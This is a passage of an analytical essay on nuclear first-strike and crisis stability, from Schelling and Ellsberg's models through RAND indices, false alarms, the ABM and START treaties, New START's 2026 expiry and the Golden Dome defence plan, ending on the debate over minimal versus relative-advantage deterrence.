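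But the United States didn't depend on silos. Submarines carried about half of American warheads, and bombers carried about half of the country's destructive power, measured by the area it could devastate. The Congressional Budget Office expected the submarines at sea and the bombers on alert to remain safe for the foreseeable future, so even a very successful attack on the silos would have left the Soviet Union open to devastating retaliation.

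Those who feared the window answered that the surviving weapons would be best suited to destroying cities, and that a president whose own cities were still standing might not dare to use them, because the Soviet Union would have enough missiles in reserve to destroy American cities in return. The Soviet Union might then gain the upper hand without disarming the United States. The argument is coherent, but it requires Soviet leaders to explode up to 2,000 warheads on American soil and then count on the president to remain calm. The Congressional Budget Office also noted that the United States would still have enough weapons to attack Soviet armies or isolated economic targets, so the president would not have to choose between destroying cities and doing nothing.

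### Reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The window scenario needed an ambitious Soviet leadership, but a government might also strike first out of fear. Schelling (1958) analyzes this fear in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a RAND paper that became a chapter of his book. He imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other thinks he is about to, and so on.

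Schelling asked whether these fears could feed on each other between two rational players, so that a small initial chance of attack grew into a large one. He gave peace a value of 1 for each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being taken by surprise −0.5. He also gave each side a known chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or by mistake. If that chance is 20 per cent on both sides, holding back has an expected value of 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both hold back. If it is above 50 per cent, both attack.

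Below 50 per cent, the layers of "he thinks that I think" make no difference. Each side can see that the other isn't frightened enough to attack, so neither has to worry that the other will attack out of fear. The chance of war stays at its initial level, unless that level is high enough to make attack certain. This is surprising because the burglar story seems to describe a gradual spiral.

Schelling found that fear can spiral if it makes people more likely to attack by mistake. Nerves can cause this, since a frightened man is more likely to pull the trigger and the sight of him frightens his opponent. Schelling showed that a well-run warning system can have the same effect. Its operators can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. A government that becomes more worried about a surprise attack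 will sensibly accept more false alarms to miss fewer real attacks. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its opponent reason to accept more false alarms too.

In the simplest version, where both sides have identical systems and are equally likely to attack deliberately, both would be safer if neither had a warning system. They would have trouble agreeing on a less drastic step, because much depends on how certain an officer must be before acting, and no inspector can observe that in advance. Schelling suggested that the richer side might benefit from paying to improve the other side's warning system.

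Herman Kahn, who worked with Wohlstetter at RAND, warned that vulnerable American weapons might tempt the Soviet Union to start a war. They might also compel it to, he wrote, because Soviet leaders might expect the United States to strike early to protect those weapons (reprinted in John Wohlstetter, *Herman Kahn*, 2010).

### When striking looks better than waiting

*The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) calculates how likely a government must think an enemy attack is before it prefers to strike first. Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, described his approach as partly an attempt to formalise Wohlstetter's reasoning. In his model, each government chooses between Strike, an all-out nuclear attack, and Wait, its best alternative. In slightly simplified notation, S1 is the value of striking first, S2 is the value of being struck first, and P is the value of peace,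 meaning any outcome without all-out war. The fourth quantity, *q*, is the government's estimate of the chance that its opponent will strike if the government waits.

Striking is worth S1. Waiting is worth P if no attack comes and S2 if one does, so on average it is worth (1 − *q*)P + *q*S2. The government does better by striking when S1 is greater than this, which means when

*q* > (P − S1) / (P − S2)

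Ellsberg called the fraction on the right the "critical risk".

Suppose that P is 0 and S2 is −100. If the opponent's weapons are well protected, many of them will survive a first strike and retaliate, so S1 might be −90. The critical risk is then 90/100, or 0.9, and the government should wait unless it is almost sure that an attack is coming. If the opponent's weapons are exposed, a first strike will destroy most of them, so S1 might rise to −20 and the critical risk would fall to 0.2. The government still regards starting a nuclear war as a disaster, but a one in four chance of being attacked would now be enough to make it strike. Wohlstetter and Rowen's figure of one in fifteen for Soviet leaders in a crisis comes from the same fraction.

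A political crisis also has much more effect when weapons are exposed. Suppose a government is losing a limited war, so its payoff without a nuclear attack falls from 0 to −10. The critical risk falls only from 0.9 to 0.89 if S1 is −90, but from 0.2 to 0.11 if S1 is −20. If S1 is −20 and the payoff without a nuclear attack falls below that, the government will do better by striking even if it is sure that nobody is about to attack it.

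Ellsberg used the model to criticise the plan to station exposed, slow-reacting missiles in Europe. He accepted the usual argument that more American weapons would make attacking worse for the Soviet Union, but thought the effect would be small because a Soviet first strike would destroy most of the missiles. They would mainly make an American first strike much worse for the Soviet Union. In an invented example, the missiles lower the Soviet Union's S1 from −60 to −61 and its S2 from −80 to −122. Its critical risk then falls from 0.75 to 0.5, even though attacking has become slightly less attractive. The missiles would also increase what the United States could gain by striking first, so Soviet leaders would have more reason to expect an attack, and a smaller risk of one would be enough to make them strike first. Submarines and sheltered missiles would mainly lower S1, which raises the critical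 risk.

The Congressional Budget Office raised the same objection in 1978 to putting the MX, a large and accurate new missile, in the existing Minuteman silos. If the United States fired first, the MX could destroy over 90 per cent of Soviet land-based missiles, and the Soviet Union relied on such missiles more than the United States did. Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy the MX in its silos, so in a crisis Soviet leaders would have both a strong reason to attack it and a good chance of success. The office thought that cruise missiles carried by bombers would cause less alarm. They were accurate enough to destroy silos but would take several hours to arrive, so they suited retaliation better than a surprise attack.

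Ellsberg acknowledged that no one could measure these values precisely, and he called the framework at most "a machine for asking useful questions". He thought that officials who rejected such models as too simple then made decisions using cruder ones they never wrote down.

### Measuring the stability of whole arsenals

In October 1958, as the United States was preparing for talks on surprise attack, McRae, Lowry and Harrison wrote *Stability a Criterion for Evaluating Inspection and Control Systems*. It was an early attempt at a measure of stability that analysts could calculate from lists of weapons and use to compare real arsenals. They assumed that a rational aggressor would attack only if it could do a critical level of damage to its enemy's cities while keeping the damage to its own below a level it would accept. They then ranked the combinations of what each side could achieve by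 attacking first, from very stable, where neither could gain anything, to very unstable, where both could win. They concluded that stability would decline as missiles improved, unless shelters and defences kept pace.

Thirty years later, Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general, and his colleagues at RAND took a similar approach in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988). They compared how badly each side would fare if it struck first with how badly it might fare if it waited and the enemy struck first. They called a situation stable if, during a crisis, neither side would believe that the other had a motive to attack first. This test is more demanding than deterrence because it considers what each government believes about the other's motives as well as what each would choose. Kent and Thaler developed the method further in RAND's *First-Strike Stability*.

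To calculate the index from this work, the analyst divides each side's losses from striking first by its losses from being struck first, then multiplies the two ratios. If peace has a value of zero, each ratio is the same as Ellsberg's critical risk. Two well-protected forces with ratios of 0.9 give an index of 0.81, and two exposed forces with ratios of 0.2 give an index of 0.04. An index of 1 means neither side could reduce its losses by going first.

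Kent and colleagues found no undue instability between the American and Soviet forces of the late 1980s. They also found that reducing the number of weapons alone would do little to improve stability and might make it worse, because the types of weapons and how they are based matter more than the totals. In the illustration with 1,000 silos and ten-warhead missiles, if both forces were halved, an attacker could destroy 480 of the 500 silos with 100 missiles. The exchange would be as favourable to the attacker as before, but only 20 silos would survive instead of 40. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, again judged first-strike stability to be robust, and found that nationwide missile defences would generally erode it.

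Choosing an index involves choosing a theory of how wars start, as the case where only one side is vulnerable shows. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a university course note, subtracts where RAND's index divides. It calculates the extra damage each side would suffer by waiting to strike second, then multiplies the two results. If one side would suffer no extra damage, the product is zero and the note classifies the situation as stable, as it does the period of American superiority from 1962 to 1967. With a ratio of 0.2 for the United States and 1 for the Soviet Union, RAND's index would be 0.2, which is low. Multiplying the differences makes sense if the danger comes from each side fearing the other, because a side that cannot reduce its own damage by attacking first has no defensive reason to do so. But a government with exposed weapons might also fire them early to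 avoid losing its only means of retaliation, and neither index counts that motive because both consider only the damage a country itself suffers.

### Desperation and fatalism

Paul Davis, another RAND analyst, thought that studies of first-strike stability usually overemphasized the vulnerability of weapons. In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, Davis (1989) began by writing short stories in which a national leader plausibly decided to order a first strike. He drew on history, fiction, war games and discussions with people who planned nuclear operations. He then compared the stories with psychological research on errors in decision-making and arranged the leaders' reasons in a branching diagram.

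In most of the branches, the leader acts out of desperation or fatalism instead of calculating an advantage. Davis singled out three "dangerous ideas": that total war is inevitable and imminent, that the enemy is almost certain to go first if we don't, and that the cost of going second is high. In Ellsberg's terms, the first two raise *q* towards 1, and a leader can come to believe them whether or not anyone's weapons are exposed. Only the third concerns the difference between S1 and S2, the quantity that calculations of missile exchanges measure.

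Davis also doubted that a leader in a crisis would weigh outcomes the way leaders do in the models. People tend to ignore small probabilities, exaggerate the merits of the option they favour, and see an opponent as purely malevolent. A desperate leader may concentrate on the best case. For example, if an adviser reported that an attack would probably destroy 90 per cent of the enemy's silos, with a 5 per cent chance of destroying only 75 per cent, the leader might dismiss the worse outcome even though it would mean 150 more missiles coming back.

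There are also reasons to expect caution from political leaders. They are seldom overawed by technical military calculations, usually seek a range of advice, and care enormously about avoiding the destruction of even a small part of their country. Davis found this reassuring on average, though he worried about leaders under extreme stress and about military commanders who might have the authority to fire in some circumstances. His main practical suggestion was to keep reminding leaders that a first strike would not save their country. If S1 and S2 are both national destruction, going second is almost no worse than going first, and a leader who understands this has little reason to strike first.

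Davis's evidence is suggestive at best. Nobody has had to decide whether to begin a nuclear war between two heavily armed states, so he relied on invented scenarios, laboratory studies and analogies such as Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor. He acknowledged that nobody can validate models like his empirically, and valued them mainly for making reasoning explicit. Still, the models reveal a gap in the earlier theory, because an arsenal can score well on RAND's index while its owner is convinced that war is coming.

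### Whether a first-strike advantage is enough

The political scientist Robert Powell raised a different objection in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989). He argued that first-strike advantages matter only in combination with other factors, and that strategists had paid too much attention to them. He studied games that are completely stable even though each side would do better to strike first than to be struck, and identified four general conditions that guarantee this stability.

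A first-strike advantage may not lead to war, for two reasons. First, *q* depends on another government, which is making the same calculation and also prefers peace. Second, a government in a crisis can back down instead of striking or waiting. Suppose that conceding is worth −15, striking first −20 and being struck first −100. If a concession would end the danger of attack, the government should concede, however much it had feared an attack.

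But how sure a government must be that conceding will prevent an attack depends on how vulnerable the weapons are. With these numbers, striking becomes better than conceding if the chance that the opponent will attack anyway is above 5/85, or about 6 per cent. If the opponent's weapons are well protected and striking first is worth −90, the threshold is 88 per cent. Backing down is therefore a fairly safe way out when weapons are secure, but when they are exposed it works only if the government can be almost certain that its opponent will stand down in return.

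Powell (2009), in *Stability and the lack of control*, also considered crises among more than two nuclear superpowers. With M superpowers, a crisis is completely stable if the probability of war needed to justify a first strike is above (M − 1)/M, which is two-thirds for three superpowers and four-fifths for five. If that probability is lower, the crisis may still be stable, but the result no longer guarantees it. Powell's results therefore count against the claim that any first-strike advantage is dangerous, but they don't show that a very large one is safe.

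History also suggests that fear of imminent attack rarely causes wars by itself. The usual examples of preemptive war are the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, and historians dispute how well each fits. In 1914 the supposed advantage lay in mobilising before the enemy. Van Evera's *Causes of War* treats both mobilising first and striking first as kinds of first-move advantage. Many more wars began because a government wanted to gain territory or stop a rival from growing stronger.

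That record is weak evidence about nuclear weapons, because in most conventional wars a surprise attack could not destroy nearly all of the victim's forces in an hour. It does suggest that governments are usually reluctant to act on fear alone. They may hope the danger will pass, or want the other side to be blamed for starting the war.

Preemptive wars may also be rare because governments avoid the crises most likely to cause them. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, presents a model in which the incentive to strike first depends on the other side's second-strike capability and on what each side expects the other to do. In the model, an incentive for either side to strike first with nuclear weapons greatly reduces the probability of conventional war. Governments have good reason not to start a border clash that they know could set off a nuclear exchange. If this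 is right, leaders in the 1950s may have been careful partly because bombers were exposed, so the absence of nuclear war in that decade doesn't show that the exposure was harmless. By the same reasoning, protecting nuclear forces could make conventional wars more likely, because it would remove some of the fear that had prevented them.

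## Protecting retaliatory forces, by design and by treaty

Fear may have made governments careful while their bombers were vulnerable, but neither superpower wanted to depend on it. Both spent heavily on weapons that would be hard to destroy. Later they negotiated limits on each other's missiles and defences, because a country cannot fully protect its ability to retaliate by acting alone.

### Hardening, dispersal and hiding

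A hardened silo protects a missile from all but very close explosions. It also lets the owner wait, since the missile doesn't have to leave its base to survive. But the enemy can find a silo and aim at it for decades, so the protection lasts only until enemy missiles are accurate enough to land very close.

Dispersal stops one bomb from destroying many weapons. Wohlstetter also argued that an enemy with more bases to hit must send a larger raid, which is harder to coordinate and easier to detect. But a new base usually costs more than the extra weapon that would destroy it. Dispersal also gives more people some control over the weapons, which raises the risk of accidents.

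Glenn Kent, who later worked on RAND's index of first-strike stability, faced this trade-off in the 1960s as an Air Force officer in the Pentagon. Kent (2008) recalls in *Thinking About America's Defense* that Harold Brown, the Pentagon's research director, wanted to know how many Minuteman III missiles to build and how many warheads to put on each. Engineering data suggested that a missile with four warheads cost twice as much as a missile with one, and a missile with nine cost three times as much. Putting many warheads on a few missiles therefore cost less per warhead, but it gave the enemy fewer targets to destroy.

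As with Rovere's ten bombers, if *p* is the chance that one warhead destroys its target and the enemy spreads *A* warheads evenly over *N* silos, the share of the force that survives is

(1 − *p*)^(*A*/*N*)

At Kent's prices, the cost of the force is proportional to the square root of the product of the number of silos and the total number of warheads. He found that the cheapest force that keeps a required number of warheads after an attack is one in which 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent, of the warheads survive. If the Soviet Union attacked with 800 warheads, each with an even chance of success, and the United States needed 600 warheads afterwards, the cheapest force would have about 550 silos and 1,630 warheads, or about three warheads per missile. This was very close to the 550 missiles and 1,650 warheads that the Pentagon was already planning. Kent admitted that other assumptions would have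 given other answers. But although he considered only how to survive an attack, his result favoured the multiple warheads that negotiators would later try to ban.

Mobile weapons survive because the enemy doesn't know where to aim. On land this meant moving nuclear missiles among civilians, and Wohlstetter expected truck convoys on European roads to cause serious political trouble for the allies. Submarines avoided that problem and were much harder to find, but their communication with the people who would order them to fire was less certain.

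In the early 1970s the Navy multiplied the average chances of success at each step and presented an analysis in which Soviet submarines "never" managed to find, follow and sink an American missile submarine. Kent's colleague Jasper Welch used the Navy's own probabilities to simulate many separate encounters, and occasionally the Soviets succeeded at every step. Kent used the result to argue against moving all the missiles to sea. He admits that he also wanted the Navy to stop publishing studies of how vulnerable Air Force weapons were. But his argument for keeping several kinds of weapons is sound, because a Soviet breakthrough against one kind would have left the others intact.

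### Airborne alert and launch on warning

Other measures protect a weapon by getting it off the ground before it can be hit. Airborne alert, which keeps armed bombers constantly in flight, protects them even against an attack without warning, but it led to the accidents Wohlstetter had warned of. The Air Force kept some B-52s armed with hydrogen bombs in the air for most of the 1960s. One collided with its tanker over Palomares, Spain, in 1966, and another crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968. Both accidents scattered plutonium, and the Air Force ended the flights after the second.

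Launch on warning means firing missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before the enemy's warheads arrive. It can save missiles in silos no matter how accurate the enemy's missiles become, and it costs little because it needs no new silos or submarines. But a missile takes only about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and less from a submarine near the coast. A president might have ten minutes or less to decide based on sensor data, and nobody can call the missiles back after launch. The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever is left.

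The United States and Russia keep almost all their deployed missiles ready for immediate launch. This makes launch on warning possible but doesn't commit either government to it. A government that plans to ride out an attack may also want its missiles ready, so that it can fire the survivors before a second wave arrives or its command system collapses. Other nuclear states accept more delay. India and Pakistan store their warheads apart from their missiles, and Britain's one submarine on patrol would probably need several days' notice to fire.

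Wohlstetter's proposed remedies, alertness, dispersal and mobility, reduce the risk of a deliberate attack, but he thought that they increase the risk of an unintended war "to a smaller extent but still significantly". He was concerned about mechanical failures, such as two accidents with B-47 bombers in 1958, as well as officers acting without orders and governments misreading an ambiguous signal. He recommended reducing the chance of accidents wherever this did not make the force correspondingly easier to attack.

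Some measures that protect a force from surprise attack raise the risk of mistaken launch much more than others. Missiles in strong silos or hidden submarines can wait while their owner checks whether an alarm is real. A force that depends on taking off or firing within minutes has no time for that check, so anything that makes it safer from surprise also makes it more likely to launch on a false alarm.

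### How "fail-safe" worked

The Air Force found a partial solution for bombers, which it called "fail-safe" and later "positive control". When a serious but uncertain warning came in, the bombers took off so that a real attack would not catch them on the ground. They flew towards their targets but had orders to turn back unless they received a specific instruction to continue, so nobody had to recall them if the warning proved false.

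The alternative was to send the bombers off with orders to attack unless recalled. Suppose 500 bombers take off and each has a one in 10,000 chance of missing the recall message. The chance that at least one bomber flies on to the Soviet Union is then 5 per cent for a single false alarm and 63 per cent over twenty. Wohlstetter wrote that of all the poor ways to start a war, letting a few bombers go ahead because they had missed a message "would be perhaps the worst". Under fail-safe, a bomber that misses its message turns back, so the same radio fault does no harm in a false alarm. In a real attack, it would reduce the retaliating force by an average of one-twentieth of a bomber.

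Fail-safe gave American leaders more time to decide, but Soviet leaders still could not tell what the bombers were doing. In 1958 the Soviet Union complained at the United Nations that American bombers set off towards it whenever radar operators saw false signals on their screens. The complaint was based on an inaccurate news report, and the United States replied that it had never launched such flights except in planned exercises. Even so, a real fail-safe launch would have looked on Soviet radar just like an attack. The procedure also could not be used for missiles.

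### Two false alarms

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The same picture appeared at Strategic Air Command and in the Pentagon's command centres. Officers alerted the missile crews. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. Within about six minutes, officers had checked the satellites and radars directly and found that none had detected a launch. Data simulating an attack, meant for an exercise or test, had entered the live warning system.

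In the Soviet case, there was less time to check the warning. On September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet warning satellites, south of Moscow. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. The satellite system reported one missile launched from the United States, and then four more. Ground radars could not yet have detected a missile at that distance. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later said he did not expect the United States to start a nuclear war with only five missiles and did not fully trust the new system. Soviet investigators traced the signals to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

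Petrov may have prevented a nuclear war, as people often say, but much of the story comes from his own later accounts. His job was to report an attack, not to order a reply, and his superiors might also have waited for radar evidence. It is clearer that he had to make his judgement before any independent evidence could reach him, whereas the Americans in 1979 had other sensors to consult.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan used many such incidents to compare two theories. One holds that organisations can run dangerous technology almost without accidents if they train constantly, learn from mistakes and provide backups. The other, developed by the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are complex and leave little time between one failure and the next. Sagan found that the details of the American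 nuclear record favoured Perrow's theory, although the absence of an accidental war had seemed to support the first.

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, fired at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to sound as the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed that a war had begun, and an officer had to stop them on the runway.

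Sagan was especially interested in safeguards that create new dangers. The B-52 that crashed near Thule in 1968 was there to monitor the base's early-warning radar, so that SAC could tell a Soviet attack on the radar from an ordinary communications failure. If the bomber had hit the base and one of its bombs had exploded, SAC would have seen what it expected at the start of a Soviet attack: signs of a nuclear explosion and the simultaneous loss of contact with the radar and the bomber.

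Some other safeguard worked in each of these cases, but decades of peace are weak evidence that the risk was small. If the chance of an accidental nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year, there would still have been a 64 per cent chance of getting through 45 years without one.

### Why the superpowers limited defences

Kent's work in the Pentagon helped persuade the American government not to try to defend cities against missiles, although doing so seems an obvious precaution if accidents can never be ruled out.

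In 1962 the Army presented a study of Nike-X, a proposed defence that would destroy incoming warheads with nuclear-armed interceptors. The study assumed that the Soviet Union would fire two missiles at each target, each carrying one warhead and nine decoys that looked the same on radar. The defenders would fire two interceptors at each object, so a site would need 40 to engage both missiles. If each interceptor had an even chance of success, the site would have about a 56 per cent chance of stopping both warheads. Kent remembered that Schelling, who had taught him at Harvard, told students to think about which side has the last move. Soviet planners had it, because they could watch the Army install its 40 interceptors and then aim three missiles at that target instead of two. The third would meet no defence. They could also attack a city without interceptors.

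Kent's own study, finished in 1964, allowed the Soviet attack to change in response to each American measure. To keep 70 per cent of its population alive, the United States would have to spend $28 billion. Nearly half of this would go to missile defence, and the rest to shelters, strikes on Soviet missiles, bomber defence and anti-submarine warfare. The Soviet Union could then build more missiles, and the United States would have to spend more to get back to 70 per cent.

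The outcome of a race between American defences and Soviet missiles depended on which side could afford to continue. The published study estimated that the United States would need to spend 80 cents for every extra dollar of Soviet spending to hold survival at 70 per cent, and $1.70 to hold it at 90 per cent. By these figures the lower goal looked affordable. But Kent's team had converted Soviet costs at the official exchange rate, and later realised that this made American defences look too cheap. With Soviet missiles priced like American ones, the figures rose to about $2 and probably $6, and the team showed these to Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense. The case against the lower goal therefore depended on the correction, but the higher goal required the United States to outspend the Soviet Union even at the official rate.

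McNamara concluded that the United States would probably lose this race. Critics would also point out that 70 per cent survival still meant some 60 million dead. McNamara proposed instead to seek a treaty against nationwide defences, which might then make limits on offensive weapons possible. That year, the Pentagon dropped damage limitation from its main statement of strategic aims.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972. It banned nationwide missile defences but allowed each side two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. An amendment in 1974 cut this to one site each. The Soviet Union chose Moscow, and the United States chose its silos in North Dakota, then closed the site within months of completing it.

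Figures from a 1991 calculation by Kent illustrate how much a weak defence could do against the few missiles left after a first strike. Against a full attack of 1,000 warheads, 200 interceptors that each had a 70 per cent chance of success would stop 140. But if the country with the interceptors strikes first and leaves its enemy only 40 missiles with one warhead each, it can fire five interceptors at every warhead. If the interceptors work independently and the enemy has no decoys, each warhead has a 0.3^5, or 0.24 per cent, chance of getting through, and there is a 91 per cent chance that none does.

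Deterrence by retaliation therefore needs both protected weapons and exposed societies. If the weapons are vulnerable, each side has a reason to strike first, even when both sides' cities are exposed. Weapons that survive a first strike still deter very little if the enemy can intercept them. A government can protect its own weapons with silos and submarines, but it depends on its rival to leave the rival's cities undefended, so this kind of stability required a treaty. It made sense for the treaty to let each side defend a field of silos but not the whole country, because that protected weapons while leaving cities exposed. Advocates of MAIM later took this arrangement as a model.

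Mere suspicion of a defence can also drive an arms race. In the 1960s American intelligence reported possible missile defences at about 40 sites around Tallinn in Estonia. War planners assigned five warheads to each site, 200 in all. Three analysts in McNamara's office called this "ridiculous", but Kent showed that the number was about right if the defences were as good as intelligence feared. Of 1,000 warheads, 520 would get through if none were aimed at the sites, and 694 if 200 were. The sites turned out to be defences against aircraft. Kent also recommended putting three warheads on Minuteman III rather than two larger ones, partly because three would give a Soviet defence more to shoot at.

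Many people found the treaty's logic perverse. When McNamara explained it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin replied that defence was moral and attack was not. Wohlstetter thought no defence could reliably protect cities from a carefully planned surprise attack, but in 1958 he had argued for some defence in case a war began by accident. The attack would then be smaller and less organised, and he thought defences, shelters and counterattacks might raise the number of survivors from 50 million to 120 million. McNamara's argument doesn't fully answer this, because the Soviet Union could cancel out an American defence by building more missiles, but that would not help a single missile fired by mistake get through.

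### START II and multiple warheads

The ABM Treaty came too late to stop multiple warheads. In January 1993 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II, which would have banned them on land-based missiles because they give an advantage to whoever strikes first. The ban did not cover submarine-launched missiles, which are hard to attack.

The US Senate approved START II in 1996 by 87 votes to 4. The Russian parliament delayed its approval, at times to protest against American bombing in Iraq and Kosovo and the expansion of NATO. It approved the treaty in April 2000 on the condition that the United States keep the ABM Treaty. It also wanted the Senate to ratify a 1997 agreement on which defences the ABM Treaty allowed, but the Senate never did. On June 13, 2002, the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty to build defences against smaller missile powers. The next day,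 Russia abandoned START II, which had never taken effect.

Russia's condition followed from the same logic as the ABM Treaty. Giving up land-based missiles with multiple warheads would have made Russian silos less tempting to attack, but it would have left Russia fewer warheads to overwhelm American missile defences. The United States went ahead largely on its own, retiring the ten-warhead MX by 2005. It now keeps one warhead on each of its 400 deployed land-based missiles. Russia kept missiles with several warheads.

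### After New START

New START, which came into force in 2011, limited the total number of weapons instead of particular types. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, each side could deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads and 700 launchers. The treaty also provided for inspections and regular exchanges of data. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over American support for Ukraine, and both sides stopped sharing data. American officials nevertheless found no large-scale Russian breach of the limits.

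New START expired on February 5, 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its limits informally for another year. Donald Trump called this a "good idea," but Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that the United States never formally replied. Trump asked for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead. Six days later, the Russian foreign minister said that Russia would respect the old limits only as long as the United States did. China, which Washington wants to include, refused to join talks, arguing that the United States and Russia have far larger arsenals and should cut first.

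Defenders of the American decision point out that the treaty was already failing. NIPP (2026), an American defence policy institute, quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying that Russia had stopped implementing it three years earlier. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, thinks its limits dated from before China's rapid nuclear expansion. These criticisms are fair, but nothing has replaced the treaty. When Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, they promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial critical of all three leaders, there were still no negotiations on limits by December.

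The United States and Russia could quickly expand their deployed arsenals by putting stored warheads on existing missiles and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that both arsenals could nearly double, but considers a full expansion highly unlikely. Where the warheads go matters as much as how many there are. The United States could realistically add 400 to 500 to its submarines over many months, which would give Russia little new reason to strike first because it can't find the submarines. About half of the American land-based missiles could carry three warheads instead of one. An attacker who aimed two warheads at one of those silos would then destroy three warheads instead of one, an advantage that START II was meant to remove. Loading bombers would be quickest, taking days or weeks, but the federation warns that it would expose the weapons to accidents and terrorist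 attacks.

### Golden Dome

The United States is also planning a much larger missile defence. Trump's executive order of January 2025 called for protection against missile attacks by any country, including Russia and China. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that a system able to do this would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the Golden Dome programme, has put the cost of his own plan at $185 billion over ten years. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that in September he described a narrower aim. The first stage, due by 2028, would defend against small nuclear powers and against "decapitation", a surprise attack on the country's leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would rely on newer technology. Flight tests of space-based interceptors are planned to begin in 2027.

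Lamb and Grego (2026) argue in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* that there is no prospect of stopping a major Russian or Chinese attack in the foreseeable future. The defence would have to destroy hundreds or thousands of missiles or warheads hidden among decoys, and the United States has spent over $500 billion on missile defence in seven decades without showing that it can stop even one under realistic conditions. If they are right, the United States will remain vulnerable to a full attack even with Golden Dome.

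Its effect on stability depends more on how it handles smaller attacks. Protecting leaders from a surprise attack helps a government ride it out, which should reduce the pressure to launch on warning. But Lamb and Grego list a "ragged retaliation" among the smaller attacks that some experts want to defend against, and this is what a country might manage after losing most of its weapons to a first strike. Russian and Chinese planners can't be sure which purpose an interceptor will serve. China has more reason to worry because it has fewer missiles, and its cheapest response, by the reasoning that McNamara accepted in 1964, is to build more.

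## How many surviving weapons deter, and whether they can still hide

If China answers Golden Dome by building more missiles, the number it needs depends on how many have to get through. Strategists have argued about that number since Rovere proposed that ten bombers were enough. Some think a small chance of losing one or two cities will deter any government. Others think governments compare arsenals and expected losses, so a country that would fare much worse in a war is at a disadvantage long before it runs out of weapons.

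### The case for a few weapons

McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser during the Cuban missile crisis, argued in 1969 that analysts' ideas of acceptable damage had little to do with how political leaders think. He wrote that any leader would see in advance that a decision that led to the loss of one of the country's cities was a catastrophic blunder, and that ten bombs on ten cities would be "a disaster beyond history".

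The political scientist Kenneth Waltz took this view furthest. He wrote that "a minimal deterrent deters as well as a maximal one" (quoted in *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review in The National Interest). He thought that even weak and poor states could easily build small forces that would survive an attack. If no state can be highly confident of disarming another, comparing their forces is irrelevant. Forsyth (2012) wrote in *The Common Sense of Small Nuclear Arsenals* that a country with 100 weapons that lost half of them in a surprise attack could still strike back 50 times. But Forsyth assumed the 50 per cent loss, whereas Wohlstetter thought an analyst had to calculate that figure.

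Bundy's side has a good answer to Wohlstetter's calculations, which is that the defender can deter an attack without having good odds of retaliating. Suppose that a successful first strike is worth 1 to the attacker, not attacking is worth 0, and retaliation against a few cities is worth −100. If *r* is the chance of retaliation, attacking is worth (1 − *r*) − 100*r*, which is positive only if *r* is below 1/101, or about 1 per cent. A fault shared by all the attacker's missiles could make retaliation that likely even if the defender's bases were badly exposed.

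The result changes if waiting also looks bad, as it does in Ellsberg's model. If waiting is worth −20, attacking is better whenever *r* is below 21/101, or about 21 per cent. A few exposed weapons may therefore deter a government that merely hopes to gain something, but not one that expects to be attacked. Bundy wrote mainly about the first kind of government and Wohlstetter worried about the second, which explains much of their disagreement.

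Wohlstetter also argued that modest civil defences could keep the damage from ten delivered bombs tolerable, but probably no modern government would agree.

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, extended the argument from deterring attacks to bargaining in crises. He argued that under MAD, extra weapons can't protect their owner's people, so the outcome of a crisis depends on how much each side cares about the dispute and how much risk it will run. In *Rethinking the "Nuclear Revolution"*, Walt names Jervis, Waltz, Brodie and Schelling among those who developed this line of thought, which holds that a secure retaliatory force is all a state needs to protect its independence.

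### The case for relative advantage

Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, argues that leaders care about the difference between a terrible war and a worse one. He treats a nuclear crisis as a competition in risk-taking. Neither side wants a war, but each lets the danger grow, hoping the other will back down first. In his account, the side that would suffer less in a war can accept more risk.

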